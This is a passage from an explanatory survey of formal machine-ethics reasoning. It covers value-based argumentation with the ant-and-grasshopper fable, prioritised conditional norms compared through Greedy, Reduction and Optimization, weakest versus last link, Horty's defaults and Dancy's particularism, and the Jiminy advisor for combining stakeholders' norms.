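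The original template considers only the state that immediately follows an action. In summer, the only immediate difference is that play promotes pleasure and work demotes it, so even the ant would play. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking the Long View*, extend the template to later consequences, which allows four arguments:

- Play, because it is pleasant. (pleasure)
- Don't play, because you may starve in winter. (life)
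- Work, because you will then have food in winter. (life)
- Don't work, because it is unpleasant. (pleasure)

Each argument against an action attacks the proposal to do it, and the proposals to work and to play attack each other. If life ranks above pleasure, the ant accepts the argument for working and admits that work is unpleasant. If the ranking is reversed, he plays and admits that he may starve.

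Looking ahead isn't always necessary. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also solve the old puzzle of a farmer who has to take a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides him. Their farmer considers one move at a time and never gets stuck. But this works because they define a value called "progress", which he demotes if he returns to an earlier state, so the labels already contain some of the planning.

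Is it wrong to rank pleasure above life? Bench-Capon points out that Achilles chose glory and an early death over a long life in obscurity, and nobody thought the worse of him. Yet both stories imply that one ought to work. To find a less subjective reason, he turns to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who arranged human needs in five levels:

1. physiological needs, such as food and shelter
2. safety
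3. love and belonging
4. esteem
5. self-actualisation, or fulfilling one's potential

In Maslow's hierarchy, food is a level 1 need, feasting together satisfies level 3 needs, and playing alone satisfies level 5 needs, or level 4 at best. If people should satisfy lower levels first, they should work in summer. But Maslow's theory of motivation describes the order in which people usually satisfy their needs. It doesn't establish that they should follow that order, so it doesn't show that Achilles was wrong to make an exception.

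### Give or refuse in winter

The levels are more useful when one person's needs conflict with another's. Bench-Capon defines three kinds of preference:

- It is selfish to put your own higher-level need above someone else's lower-level need.
- It is altruistic to put someone else's lower-level need above your own higher-level need.
- It is sacrificial to put someone else's higher-level need above your own lower-level need.

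An ethical agent must be altruistic and must not be selfish. Sacrifice goes beyond what morality requires. When their own needs and another person's are on the same level, people normally put their own first, although a mother may go hungry so that her children can eat.

By these definitions, the grasshopper is selfish if she plays because she expects the ant to give up his feast for her. In winter, the ant is selfish if he feasts while she starves, because he puts his own level 3 need above her level 1 need. So it seems he should give her the food.

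But this ignores why the grasshopper is hungry. Bench-Capon thinks the ant may justly refuse to feed her if she simply chose not to work, and he cites simulations in which norms collapse when nobody punishes violations. If the two had agreed to take turns working, the ant should keep his promise and feed her. Bench-Capon admits death is a rather harsh punishment for a summer of idleness, and suggests tolerating a first or second offence. He worries that others can exploit unlimited mercy. He does not settle whether justice or limited tolerance should come first, and thinks agents might reasonably differ.

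This makes a just ant hard to tell from a selfish one. Suppose one ant ranks justice above the grasshopper's life and her life above his own pleasure, while another ranks his own pleasure above everything. Both refuse her food and go off to the feast. They would behave differently only if the circumstances changed. If the grasshopper had been too ill to work, the just ant would have no reason to refuse, and only the selfish ant would let her starve.

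The verdict also depends on how the designer labels the actions, even when the characters and their possible actions stay much the same. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, first describe the winter choice as the ant's pleasure against the grasshopper's life, then as justice against mercy, which makes refusing look much better. In a third description, the ant enjoyed the grasshopper's singing all summer, so the food is payment for a service and justice favours handing it over.

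Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, criticises value-based frameworks for fixing in advance which argument promotes which value. His example is the Dutch debate over tax relief on mortgage interest. One might expect a believer in free markets to oppose the relief because it inflates house prices, but the Dutch liberal party defended it, apparently because it softens high tax rates on high incomes. To understand this debate, we need to consider arguments about which values the policy promotes. Verheij therefore treats "this argument promotes that value" as a statement that people can support or attack like any other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's template partly allows this, since one of its questions is whether the goal promotes the value, but an ant with a single map has no reason to ask that question.

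### Three ways to build an ant

Bench-Capon uses the story to compare three designs for an ethical agent, based on the three main traditions in moral philosophy.

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. A consequentialist ant searches ahead through the map, as a chess program does, and chooses the action with the best expected result according to a utility function supplied by the designer. It must also predict what the grasshopper will do.

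Deontologists judge actions by whether they follow the rules. To build a deontological ant, the designer can delete the transitions for forbidden actions, such as playing in summer or feeding an idler in winter. Some online systems, known as electronic institutions, work this way and offer participants only legal moves. An early one was based on Barcelona's fish market. The ant then can't break the rules, but it has no representation of them.

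Virtue ethicists judge actions by the character traits they display. Bench-Capon knew of few if any programs that do this, so he proposes his own. The ant generates arguments from the map and evaluates them in a VAF, using a ranking of values or needs. The designer chooses this ranking to reflect virtues such as altruism and exclude vices such as selfishness.

Suppose that the grasshopper has a gun, which is not on the map. The consequentialist ant refuses her the food without expecting to die, and she shoots him. The deontological ant must refuse, and she shoots him too, though he has done nothing wrong by his own standards. When she tells the third ant that he will die if he refuses, he can add this argument to his framework and give her the food. If he refuses because he wrongly thinks she is bluffing, he has been foolish but not unethical.

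This comparison is a little unfair, because the third ant survives by taking in new information, which Bench-Capon doesn't allow the other two to do. A designer could presumably let the consequentialist ant add "if I refuse, she shoots me" to his map. Bench-Capon thinks this is hard to build into software, but the third ant also has to decide whether to believe the new argument and which other arguments it attacks. He acknowledges that an agent open to other people's arguments can also be deceived and threatened, and that its estimates of risk may be unreliable.

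He concludes that each design suits a different setting. Deleting actions is the simplest and works well in small, closed systems where the designer can foresee every situation. Search suits larger problems that are still well defined. Value-based argumentation suits situations that the designer can't adequately foresee, where the agent needs to learn from others.

### When to break a norm

Deleting forbidden actions prevents agents from violating norms when doing so is justified, which Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to be able to do. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If the authorities put up bollards, one can prove that no vehicle will get in. But if somebody in the park has a heart attack, an ambulance can't reach them, and they may die because of a rule meant to keep people in the park safe.

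The authorities could replace the bollards with a notice and a fine. The ambulance driver could then enter, but the rule doesn't specify when she should, and the fine discourages justified violations as well as unjustified ones. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose giving the agent the values that the norm serves, so that it can reason from them when the norm fails. They treat norms as useful shortcuts, drawing on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that wise people reason carefully about important moral questions and then turn their answers into principles that they can apply without much thought.

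Bench-Capon and Modgil also consider the British rule of driving on the left. A stationary obstacle blocks your lane, and another car is coming towards you. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. You obey the rule in the 15 where you continue, slow down or stop. If you continue or slow down, you hit the obstacle. If you stop, you are safe but make no progress.

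You can break the rule by changing lane or by mounting the pavement. If you change lane and the other car keeps coming, you collide head-on, so anyone who ranks safety above progress will stop. If the road is clear, changing lane lets you make progress safely, while mounting the pavement still endangers pedestrians. The same ranking therefore determines whether and how to break the rule. If the designer had removed the option of crossing to the right, the car would stay behind a parked van until the van moved.

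Any list of exceptions to the rule would be incomplete, but Bench-Capon and Modgil's agent also depends on its designer's foresight. If the agent's map does not represent medical emergencies, the agent will have no argument for letting the ambulance through unless somebody supplies one.

Breaking norms also has drawbacks, even when the reasons are good. Bench-Capon points out that norms make behaviour predictable, and drivers need to know which side of the road everyone else will use. An agent that can justify breaking a norm can also get the justification wrong, a risk that doesn't arise when a physical barrier such as a bollard enforces the norm.

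Arguments can also represent norms directly instead of relying only on values. Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* uses an AATS to model obligations, prohibitions, their violation, and permissions that create exceptions. Bench-Capon and Modgil's *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) represents an exception as an argument that attacks an attack. For example, the ban on vehicles would normally attack the argument for driving into the park, but an emergency could block that attack and leave the ban in force for everyone else.

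### Is an ordering of values a virtue?

Bench-Capon and Modgil place their approach in the tradition of Aristotle. The best argument for this is that virtue ethics recognises many kinds of moral reasons and relies on practical wisdom to decide between them, and a VAF similarly contains arguments from several values and a procedure for choosing between them. A VAF also makes some vices easy to find. If an agent ranks its own pleasure above another's life, anyone can see this in the ordering of its values, but it might be hard to see in a complicated utility function.

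But the ant does not acquire his ordering through practice, and he does not care about the grasshopper, though many virtue ethicists think good motives are essential. Aristotle also prized moderation, which an ordering can't express by itself. Food matters greatly until you have enough, and then more may be gluttony. The designer could handle this by labelling a meal with + only when the ant is hungry, but then the designer, not the ant, has exercised the moderation. Bench-Capon concedes that his method is somewhat like consequentialism, since the ant still evaluates the consequences of his actions.

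He also acknowledges that the virtues and their priority come from the designer, not from any reasoning by the agent. Bench-Capon and Modgil similarly call such reasoning "quasi-moral", because software has no ethical status of its own and stands in for the people it represents. Given these limits, "virtuous" seems a fair description of the preferences built into a program, much as people call a policy generous without thinking that it has feelings. The label does not settle which preferences to build in. A designer who puts justice first and one who puts mercy first can each claim to have built a virtuous ant, even though only one of these ants would keep the grasshopper alive through the winter.

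## How do prioritised conditional norms settle conflicts between duties?

Bench-Capon's ant decides what to do by predicting consequences and ranking values. Much of the moral guidance people give one another is simpler, such as "if you borrow a book, return it". A system of prioritised conditional norms ranks rules like this one and works out which duties they produce in a given situation. When two rules conflict, the higher-ranked one should prevail. But a duty produced by one rule can trigger another rule, and people who agree on every rank can still disagree about where such a chain should end.

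### Regulative, constitutive and permissive norms

Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, discuss an old puzzle about whether a librarian should make a professor leave the university library for snoring. The puzzle can illustrate all three kinds of norm. The rule that people who misbehave must leave is a regulative norm, because it imposes a duty. The rule that snoring counts as misbehaviour is a constitutive norm, because it classifies something. A rule that professors may stay whatever they do would be a permissive norm, because it grants an exception.

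The professor's snoring is a brute fact that anyone within earshot can establish, but his misbehaviour is an institutional fact that holds only because the library's rules count snoring as misbehaviour.

Constitutive norms reduce the number of rules a designer has to write. In their paper on Jiminy, Liao and colleagues give the example of marriage, where some norms define what it takes to get married and others attach rights and duties to being married. With ten ways to marry and ten duties of married people, a designer could write 20 norms instead of 100. The idea of linking situations to features, and features to decisions, is often named after the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross, who gave the example of the promise and the accident.

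A permissive norm has the same "if … then" form as a regulative one, but it can only remove a duty. *Prioritized Norms and Defaults in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an acquaintance who tells you that you needn't have a drink with him at a party. An argument based on this norm can defeat the argument that you ought to have the drink, but it can't establish that you ought to stay sober.

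### Duties from facts and duties from other duties

Suppose that doctors who visit a patient ought to wash their hands. Factual detachment derives a duty from this norm when its condition is true, so a doctor who visits a patient ought to wash her hands. Deontic detachment requires only that the condition be a duty, so a doctor who ought to visit a patient ought to wash her hands, whether or not she goes.

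Deontic detachment is useful for planning, since a doctor needs to know about the duty to wash before reaching the bedside. It is less attractive when the doctor doesn't intend to go. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) note in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* that logicians still disagree about it, because it seems right in some cases and wrong in others.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the best-known difficulty in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). It consists of four statements about a man called Jones:

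- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

All four could be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic can't represent both features. In this logic, O*p* means that *p* is true in every ideal situation, where everyone does what they ought to do. If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* are both true, then so is O*q*. As long as at least one ideal situation exists, O*p* and O¬*p* can't both be true.

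Let *g* mean that Jones goes and *t* that he tells his neighbours he is coming. The natural translation of the four statements is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*. The first two give O*t* and the last two give O¬*t*, which contradict each other.

Changing the translation avoids the contradiction but makes one of the statements redundant. If we write the rule about telling them as *g* → O*t*, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in classical logic a conditional with a false condition is true. The same fact implies that if he goes, he ought to burn down their barn. If we instead write the rule about not telling them as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*g*, because Jones goes in every ideal situation. But the opposite advice, O(¬*g* → *t*), follows from O*g* for the same reason.

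Jones never stays at home in an ideal situation, so we can't use ideal situations to work out what he should do if he stays. The rule that he shouldn't say he is coming is a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies when someone violates another duty. Rules about apologies, compensation and damage control are also contrary-to-duty norms, so a machine that could reason only about ideal situations would have no guidance once something had gone wrong.

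Systems of conditional norms treat a norm as a rule for deriving duties, not as a statement about ideal situations. In the systems that Liao and colleagues study, a known fact defeats any argument for the opposite conclusion. Given the fact that Jones is staying at home, the program can't derive that he ought to go, so the rule about telling his neighbours doesn't apply. The program derives only that he ought not to say he is coming.

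This is sensible advice, but the output no longer includes the duty to go or any sign that Jones has let his neighbours down. If he could still go and the designer leaves his staying at home (¬*g*) out of the facts, the program derives that he ought to go and tell them. An agent's own failure should probably count as a fact only once it is too late to put right, because otherwise an agent could escape a duty by deciding not to do it.

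### Ranked norms

Liao and colleagues define a hierarchical abstract normative system as a list of four items, ⟨L, N, C, r⟩:

- L contains a finite number of basic propositions, their negations, and ⊤, which is always true.
- N is a finite set of regulative norms. Each norm is a pair (a, x) of items from L, meaning that if a holds, x ought to hold.
- C is the context, which is the set of known facts. It always contains ⊤, and it never contains both a proposition and its negation.
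- r gives each norm a natural number as its rank, and higher numbers take priority. The system is totally ordered if no two norms have the same rank.

You can draw each norm as an arrow from its condition to its conclusion. Before conflicts are considered, the potential duties are the propositions you can reach by following arrows from the context. There is a conflict if you can reach both a proposition and its negation. The facts in the context are not themselves duties, so the fact that it is winter doesn't mean that it ought to be winter.

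The language is very limited. A norm can't have two conditions unless the designer introduces a separate proposition for their combination, and these systems contain no permissive or constitutive norms. Liao and colleagues accept these restrictions to make it easier to compare different ways of using the ranks.

Suppose a doctor is on duty. The rota requires her to visit a certain patient. A consultant has asked the staff not to disclose the patient's diagnosis today. Hospital policy, which outranks both, requires any doctor who visits a patient to disclose the diagnosis. Let *c* mean that she is on duty, *v* that she visits the patient and *d* that she discloses the diagnosis.

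| Name | Norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| visit norm | (*c*, *v*): visit the patient | 1 |
| secrecy norm | (*c*, ¬*d*): do not disclose the diagnosis | 2 |
| disclosure norm | (*v*, *d*): if you visit, disclose the diagnosis | 3 |

The context is {*c*, ⊤}. The doctor can obey any two of the norms, but not all three.

This has the same structure as a puzzle by the philosopher John Horty, in which a soldier gets orders from three officers. The Captain wants the heating on in winter, the Major wants the window shut, and the Colonel, who outranks both, wants the window open whenever the heating is on.

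### Greedy, Reduction and Optimization

Liao and colleagues compare three procedures from earlier research, which give three different answers.

The Greedy procedure repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, as a fact or as a duty derived earlier, skipping any norm whose conclusion would cause a contradiction.

1. The visit norm and the secrecy norm both apply, because the doctor is on duty. The disclosure norm doesn't apply yet, because nothing has established *v*. Greedy chooses the secrecy norm, which has the higher rank of the two, and derives ¬*d*.
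2. It then applies the visit norm and derives *v*.
3. The condition of the disclosure norm now holds, but *d* would contradict ¬*d*, so Greedy stops.

The answer is {*v*, ¬*d*}, so the doctor should visit without disclosing the diagnosis. (As printed, the formal definition would not block the disclosure norm at the last step, but the verbal description and the worked example both do.)

Reduction starts with a guessed set of conclusions. It takes every norm whose condition is in the context or the guessed set, removes the condition and keeps the rank. It then applies Greedy to these unconditional norms and accepts the guess only if Greedy returns the same set.

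1. Guess {*v*, *d*}. The conditions of all three norms hold, so the unconditional norms are *v* with rank 1, ¬*d* with rank 2 and *d* with rank 3.
2. Greedy derives *d*, rejects ¬*d* and derives *v*. The result is {*v*, *d*}, which matches the guess.
3. Now guess {*v*, ¬*d*}. The unconditional norms are the same as before, so Greedy again returns {*v*, *d*}, and the guess fails.

The only guess that matches its own result is {*v*, *d*}. Any guess that contains *v* leads to {*v*, *d*}, and any guess without *v* leads to {*v*, ¬*d*}, which contains *v*. The doctor should therefore visit and disclose the diagnosis.

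Optimization comes from Jörg Hansen's work on prioritised imperatives. It first selects norms in order of rank, starting with the highest, and keeps each one if following it along with the norms already kept would not lead to a contradiction.

1. It keeps the disclosure norm. On its own this norm produces no duty, because nothing has established *v*.
2. It keeps the secrecy norm, which produces ¬*d*.
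3. It drops the visit norm, because adding it would produce *v*, then *d*, which contradicts ¬*d*.

Optimization gives {¬*d*}, so the doctor should not disclose the diagnosis and has no duty to visit. It doesn't forbid the visit, but if she stays away she breaks only the lowest-ranked norm.

| Procedure | Duties | Norm that the doctor breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | visit, do not disclose | disclosure norm (rank 3) |
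| Reduction | visit, disclose | secrecy norm (rank 2) |
| Optimization | do not disclose | visit norm (rank 1), if she stays away |

Greedy breaks the highest-ranked norm, which seems perverse. It does so because it uses the ranks only to choose between norms that already apply, and the hospital's policy applies too late to affect the choice. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two readings of priority. On the prescriptive reading, which Greedy follows, a norm's rank determines when to apply it. On the descriptive reading, the rank measures how desirable it is that the norm is applied, which favours {*v*, *d*} here.

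Greedy's answer also changes when the doctor follows it. Once she is at the bedside, *v* is a fact and the context becomes {*c*, *v*, ⊤}. The disclosure norm now applies from the start and has the highest rank, so Greedy derives that she ought to disclose the diagnosis. All three procedures give this result, and their results differ only on what her duties are before she goes.

Pardo and colleagues note that Dung has argued against approaches like this one because they violate credulous cumulativity, the principle that when an accepted conclusion is turned into a fact, the other accepted conclusions should remain accepted. Other researchers reject the principle, arguing that a fact is stronger than a defeasible conclusion and so may defeat more arguments. This is a good reply for beliefs, since you learn something when a guess turns out to be true. It is less convincing for duties, because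 the doctor has learned nothing new by doing what the program recommended.

Liao and colleagues compare Greedy, Reduction and Optimization using Hansen's example of a party. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink (rank 3), your best friend tells you to drive everyone if you go (rank 2), and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink with him if you go (rank 1). Under Greedy, you should drink and drive. Under Reduction, you should drink and leave the car. Under Optimization, you should drive and have no duty to drink. Liao and colleagues think this last result is right.

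But the norms at the party have the same structure and ranks as the norms in the hospital. At the party, Optimization lets you skip a drink, which hardly anyone would regret, while in the hospital it lets the doctor avoid a patient so that she won't have to tell the patient the truth, which seems rather bad. All three procedures use only the structure and the ranks, and the ranks, like an ordering of values, don't record how much is at stake, so none of the procedures can treat the two cases differently.

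Reduction has its own problems. It can accept an answer that rests on circular reasoning. Suppose that you have a duty to visit someone (rank 1) and a duty not to visit them (rank 2). If you visit, you ought to take their file (rank 3), and if you take the file, you ought to visit (rank 4). Reduction accepts "do not visit", but it also accepts "visit and take the file", because guessing that you take the file raises the visit to rank 4, above the duty not to visit, even though the visit was the only reason to take the file. Liao and colleagues present an example with this structure, and another, with six norms, in which Reduction gives no answer.

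The 2016 paper calls Greedy "computationally attractive, but conceptually flawed" and recommends it only when speed matters most. The later paper doesn't claim that any of the procedures is the right logic, but it describes Greedy as efficient and the other two as computationally demanding for large sets of norms.

### Weakest link and last link

The same answers can come from arguments that attack each other. In a hierarchical abstract normative system, an argument is a fact from the context, or a path of norms that starts from one. The doctor has four arguments, leaving aside ⊤:

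- A₀: she is on duty.
- A₁: she is on duty, so she ought to visit. (rank 1)
- A₂: she is on duty, so she ought to visit, so she ought to disclose the diagnosis. (ranks 1 and 3)
- A₃: she is on duty, so she ought not to disclose it. (rank 2)

A₂ and A₃ attack each other because their conclusions conflict. To decide which attack succeeds, we need to rank the arguments using the ranks of their norms.

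The weakest link principle ranks an argument by its lowest-ranked norm. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can't be more certain than its weakest step, and John Pollock brought this idea into research on defeasible argument. The last link principle ranks an argument only by the norm that produces its conclusion.

By the weakest link principle, A₂ has strength 1 and A₃ has strength 2, so A₃ defeats A₂. Nothing defeats A₀, A₁ or A₃, so the accepted duties are {*v*, ¬*d*}, as with Greedy. By the last link principle, A₂ has strength 3, so it defeats A₃. The accepted duties are then {*v*, *d*}, as with Reduction.

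Liao and colleagues prove that this match holds in every totally ordered system. Greedy gives the same duties as the weakest link principle, and Reduction gives the same duties as the last link principle. Both results use Dung's stable extensions. Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2015), in *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic*, had already proved a similar result for a logic that works like Greedy.

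The weakest link principle needs one refinement before this works. Suppose that visiting the patient is a duty of rank 1, and that anyone who visits ought to open the window (rank 3) but also ought to keep it shut (rank 2). Both arguments about the window depend on the duty to visit, which is the weakest norm in each, so they tie. Greedy avoids the tie because it derives the visit and then applies the norm about opening the window. Liao and colleagues therefore ignore any norms that the two arguments share, so that only the rank 3 and rank 2 norms are compared.

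Optimization doesn't match either principle. A₃ defeats A₂ by the weakest link principle, but nothing attacks A₁, so the doctor still has a duty to visit. To reproduce Optimization, Liao and colleagues add further defeats. When one argument defeats another, it also defeats the part that ends with the defeated argument's weakest norm, and everything built on that part. The weakest norm in A₂ is the visit norm, and the part of A₂ that ends with it is A₁. So A₃ also defeats A₁, and the only remaining duty is {¬*d*}.

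Sometimes an argument would have to defeat another argument that it depends on. In the window example, Optimization keeps both norms about the window and drops the visit, because visiting would make a contradiction unavoidable. But the argument for opening the window depends on the visit, so it can't defeat the argument for visiting. Liao and colleagues add an extra argument, which nothing attacks, to defeat it instead. This extra argument is a formal device and doesn't represent any consideration that the doctor could cite.

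Liao and colleagues used a more intuitive method in their 2016 paper. From the norm "if you visit, disclose the diagnosis", it derived the permission "if you ought not to disclose the diagnosis, you needn't visit". In their later paper, they say they replaced this method because it couldn't always reject every argument that uses a dropped norm. The newer method is more accurate but harder to explain to a doctor.

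Pardo and colleagues report that Modgil and Prakken favour the last-link principle for conflicts between duties. A duty often depends on factual claims, but once we accept those claims, how strongly we believe them shouldn't decide which duty matters more.

Pardo and colleagues reply with an example about zombies. A zombie has slapped Rob, which is weak evidence that he is infected (rank 1). One norm forbids killing him (rank 2), but a protocol requires killing anyone who is infected (rank 3) and another norm requires locking them up (rank 1). The last link principle recommends killing Rob, because the protocol outranks the norm against killing. The weakest link principle recommends locking him up and not killing him, because the argument for killing him depends on weak evidence. This seems right, though part of the problem is that the example uses one scale for both the strength of evidence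 and the importance of norms. A designer could separate the two and specify how likely an infection must be before the protocol applies.

The dispute disappears if a system has only regulative norms and doesn't allow deontic detachment. Every argument about duties then contains a single norm, which is both its weakest and its last. But without deontic detachment, the doctor wouldn't learn of her duty to disclose the diagnosis until she reached the bedside.

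### Norms with tied or incomparable ranks

The proofs assume that no two norms have the same rank. This is a strong assumption, especially when the norms come from different parties who have never agreed on a common scale.

Suppose you have a duty to visit Ann and a duty to visit Bob, both of rank 1. To prevent infection, if you visit Ann you must not visit Bob, and if you visit Bob you must not visit Ann. Both norms have rank 2. Greedy can start with either visit, and then has to apply the norm that rules out the other one. It therefore has two answers, visiting only Ann or visiting only Bob.

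The weakest link principle gives those answers and a third, which is to visit both. The argument against visiting Bob depends on the duty to visit Ann, so its strength is 1, the same as the argument for visiting Bob. These two arguments defeat each other, as do the arguments for and against visiting Ann. The arguments for the two visits don't conflict with each other, so together they form a stable extension. A program that used this extension would send you to both patients, although both higher-ranked norms are meant to prevent this. Liao and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that their result about Greedy doesn't extend to ties.

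Pardo and colleagues prove that no simple repair is possible. Suppose that an argument attacks only arguments that it contradicts or undercuts, and that whether one argument attacks another depends only on the norms in those two arguments and their ranks. If we delete the norm that rules out visiting Ann if you visit Bob, Greedy can start with Bob, add Ann and end up with both visits. To match this result, the argument for visiting Bob must attack the argument against visiting him. If we delete the other infection norm instead, the same reasoning shows that the argument for visiting Ann must attack the argument against visiting her.

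By assumption, these attacks don't depend on which other norms exist, so both must remain when we restore the full set of norms. But together they make "visit both" acceptable again, and Greedy rejects it. Matching Greedy exactly therefore requires the rest of the system to affect whether one argument attacks another. Pardo and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the assumption, but admit that it could instead be taken as a reason to doubt the Greedy approach.

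With a partial order, some norms are not ranked relative to each other. One natural approach is to consider every total order compatible with the known priorities. If the hospital's policy outranks the other two norms but we can't compare the visit norm with the secrecy norm, there are two such orders. When the secrecy norm ranks higher, Greedy gives {*v*, ¬*d*} as before. When the visit norm ranks higher, Greedy derives *v* and then *d*. Optimization also has two answers, {¬*d*} and {*v*, *d*}. Only Reduction recommends visiting and disclosing in both cases.

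In this case, Greedy and Optimization no longer guarantee a single answer, so the simple correspondence with arguments also fails. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) addresses partially ordered priorities for defaults, but Pardo and colleagues still described the general problem as a major challenge in 2025.

### Horty's account of reasons

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty uses prioritised defaults to explain what a reason is. A default leads from a premise to a conclusion unless something interferes. Horty calls a set of defaults that someone might rely on a scenario. Given a scenario:

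- A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the scenario.
- It is conflicted if the facts and those conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- It is defeated if a triggered default with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.

A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding given that scenario. Horty's full definition also excludes defaults that support each other in a circle. It would therefore exclude the duty to visit, because that duty depends on the file and the file depends on the visit.

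For the doctor, a scenario that contains the visit and secrecy norms isn't acceptable, because the visit triggers the disclosure norm, which defeats the secrecy norm. The scenario with the visit and disclosure norms is acceptable, because both are binding and the secrecy norm isn't. Horty's approach therefore gives the same answer as Reduction.

On this account, a fact is a reason if it is the premise of a triggered default. The disclosure norm defeats the secrecy norm but doesn't stop it from being triggered, so the doctor still has a reason to keep quiet. This is close to Ross's view that an overridden duty still matters. Greedy, Reduction and Optimization, by contrast, return only the duties that are not overridden.

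Horty also allows some reasons to exclude others, an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In one of Raz's examples, a man called Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. A private school would be expensive and upset Colin's own plans, which would normally be a reason against it. The promise excludes this reason rather than outweighing it, so Colin shouldn't take it into account at all.

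Horty represents this by giving each default a name, so that the conclusion of one default can be that another is excluded. An excluded default isn't triggered, even if its premise is true. If the doctor discovers that somebody forged the consultant's request, the secrecy norm is excluded and she has no reason to keep quiet. If the request were genuine and the hospital's policy merely outranked it, she might still owe the consultant an explanation.

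The names also let us argue about priorities. A default can rank the secrecy norm below the disclosure norm, perhaps because a rule from a higher authority takes priority over a request from a lower one. Another default might favour the more recent rule. If the consultant made the request yesterday and the policy is ten years old, these defaults conflict, and deciding between them requires a further default.

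As with Modgil and Bench-Capon's arguments about the ranking of values, nothing guarantees that the argument will end.

### Dancy's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral reasoning depends on general principles. He defends this view, known as particularism, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Ross holds that having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, but Dancy argues that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third.

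For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to him. But if you find out that he stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to return it to him, rather than a weak reason that a stronger one outweighs.

He also gives an example in which a reason for one belief becomes a reason for a conflicting one. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, then its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

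If reasons behave like this, a fixed rank for "return what you borrow" won't help, because the problem is whether the borrowing counts at all. Horty replies that defaults can produce this behaviour. The theft triggers a default that excludes the one about returning borrowed things. Similarly, the drug excludes the default that leads from looking red to being red, and another default leads from looking red while drugged to being blue. The same defaults therefore provide different reasons when the facts change.

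As a matter of logic, this seems right. The fact that reasons can change sides doesn't show that no general principles explain the changes.

Dancy could object that Horty has misdescribed the reason. In Dancy's view, the reason for believing that the object is blue is that it looks red, and the drug is just a background condition that makes this a reason. Horty's reconstruction with defaults treats the whole premise, including the drug, as the reason. The difference matters for a theory of reasons, but not much for a program that only has to reach the right conclusion.

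A more serious objection is that Horty's reply only shows how to write a default for a reversal once somebody has noticed it. It doesn't show that a finite list of defaults would cover every reversal. Suppose the library had stolen the book from your friend's grandmother. You may then have a reason to give it to him after all, and the program needs another default that excludes the one about theft. Particularists expect this to go on indefinitely, and the formal theory doesn't prove them wrong.

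Defaults let a designer add an exception later without rewriting the original rule. But if the program has no rule about stolen books, it will return the book to the thief, and nothing in its reasoning will show that one is missing. A person who had never thought about stolen books would probably at least hesitate.

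## How can the norms of several stakeholders be combined?

A hospital can rank its own norms because the people who draw up the rota and those who write the disclosure policy answer to the same management. No single authority can rank the norms for a smart speaker in a family kitchen. The family, the manufacturer and the legislature may all want a say in what it does with an overheard conversation, and none of them has agreed that its norms should rank below the others'.

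Liao and colleagues designed the Jiminy advisor for such machines. It stores a separate normative system for each stakeholder, containing regulative, constitutive and permissive norms the stakeholder supplies in advance. The stakeholders share a vocabulary and a list of observed facts, but they need not share a moral theory, because the advisor uses only their norms. Liao and colleagues don't want to settle disagreements by majority vote or by always putting the law above the user. They compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above another.

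In a short summary of their work, Liao and colleagues argue against having the stakeholders settle their differences before the machine goes on sale, because the stakeholders can change during the machine's lifetime. If a smart speaker gets a new owner, it is easier to replace one set of norms than to untangle a compromise. Keeping the sets apart also lets people trace which stakeholder supported which decision.

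The machine consults the advisor only in morally sensitive situations, meaning those where the facts satisfy the conditions of at least one regulative or constitutive norm. Many of these situations are easy to resolve. If a hospital management system detects smoke, and every stakeholder's norms favour sounding the alarm over alerting the nurses' station, the advisor recommends the alarm. The number of consultations this test avoids depends on how people write the norms. In the smart speaker example, one norm applies whenever the manufacturer made the device. That is always true, so every situation counts as morally sensitive.

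### Facts, permissions and duties

The advisor builds arguments from the norms and ranks them by the kind of conclusion they reach:

- A brute fact defeats a contrary institutional fact or obligation.
- An institutional fact defeats a contrary obligation.
- A permission defeats a contrary obligation.

Ranking facts above obligations prevents wishful thinking, since a duty to do something is no evidence that anyone has done it. Permissions outrank obligations because they represent exceptions, such as letting a therapist break confidentiality if a client threatens to hurt someone. Two permissions never conflict, because you can be free to stay and also free to leave. Two contrary obligations are equally strong, so if each attacks the other, both attacks succeed.

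If a weaker argument attacks a stronger one, the stronger one defeats it, even if the designer listed the conflict in only one direction.

Liao and colleagues don't allow deontic detachment here because they regard it as problematic and computationally demanding. A duty to visit a patient therefore could not trigger a duty to disclose the diagnosis. Constitutive norms also apply only to facts, so if a company ought to register in Norway but hasn't, the advisor can't conclude that it does business there.

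### Moral dilemmas and normative conflicts

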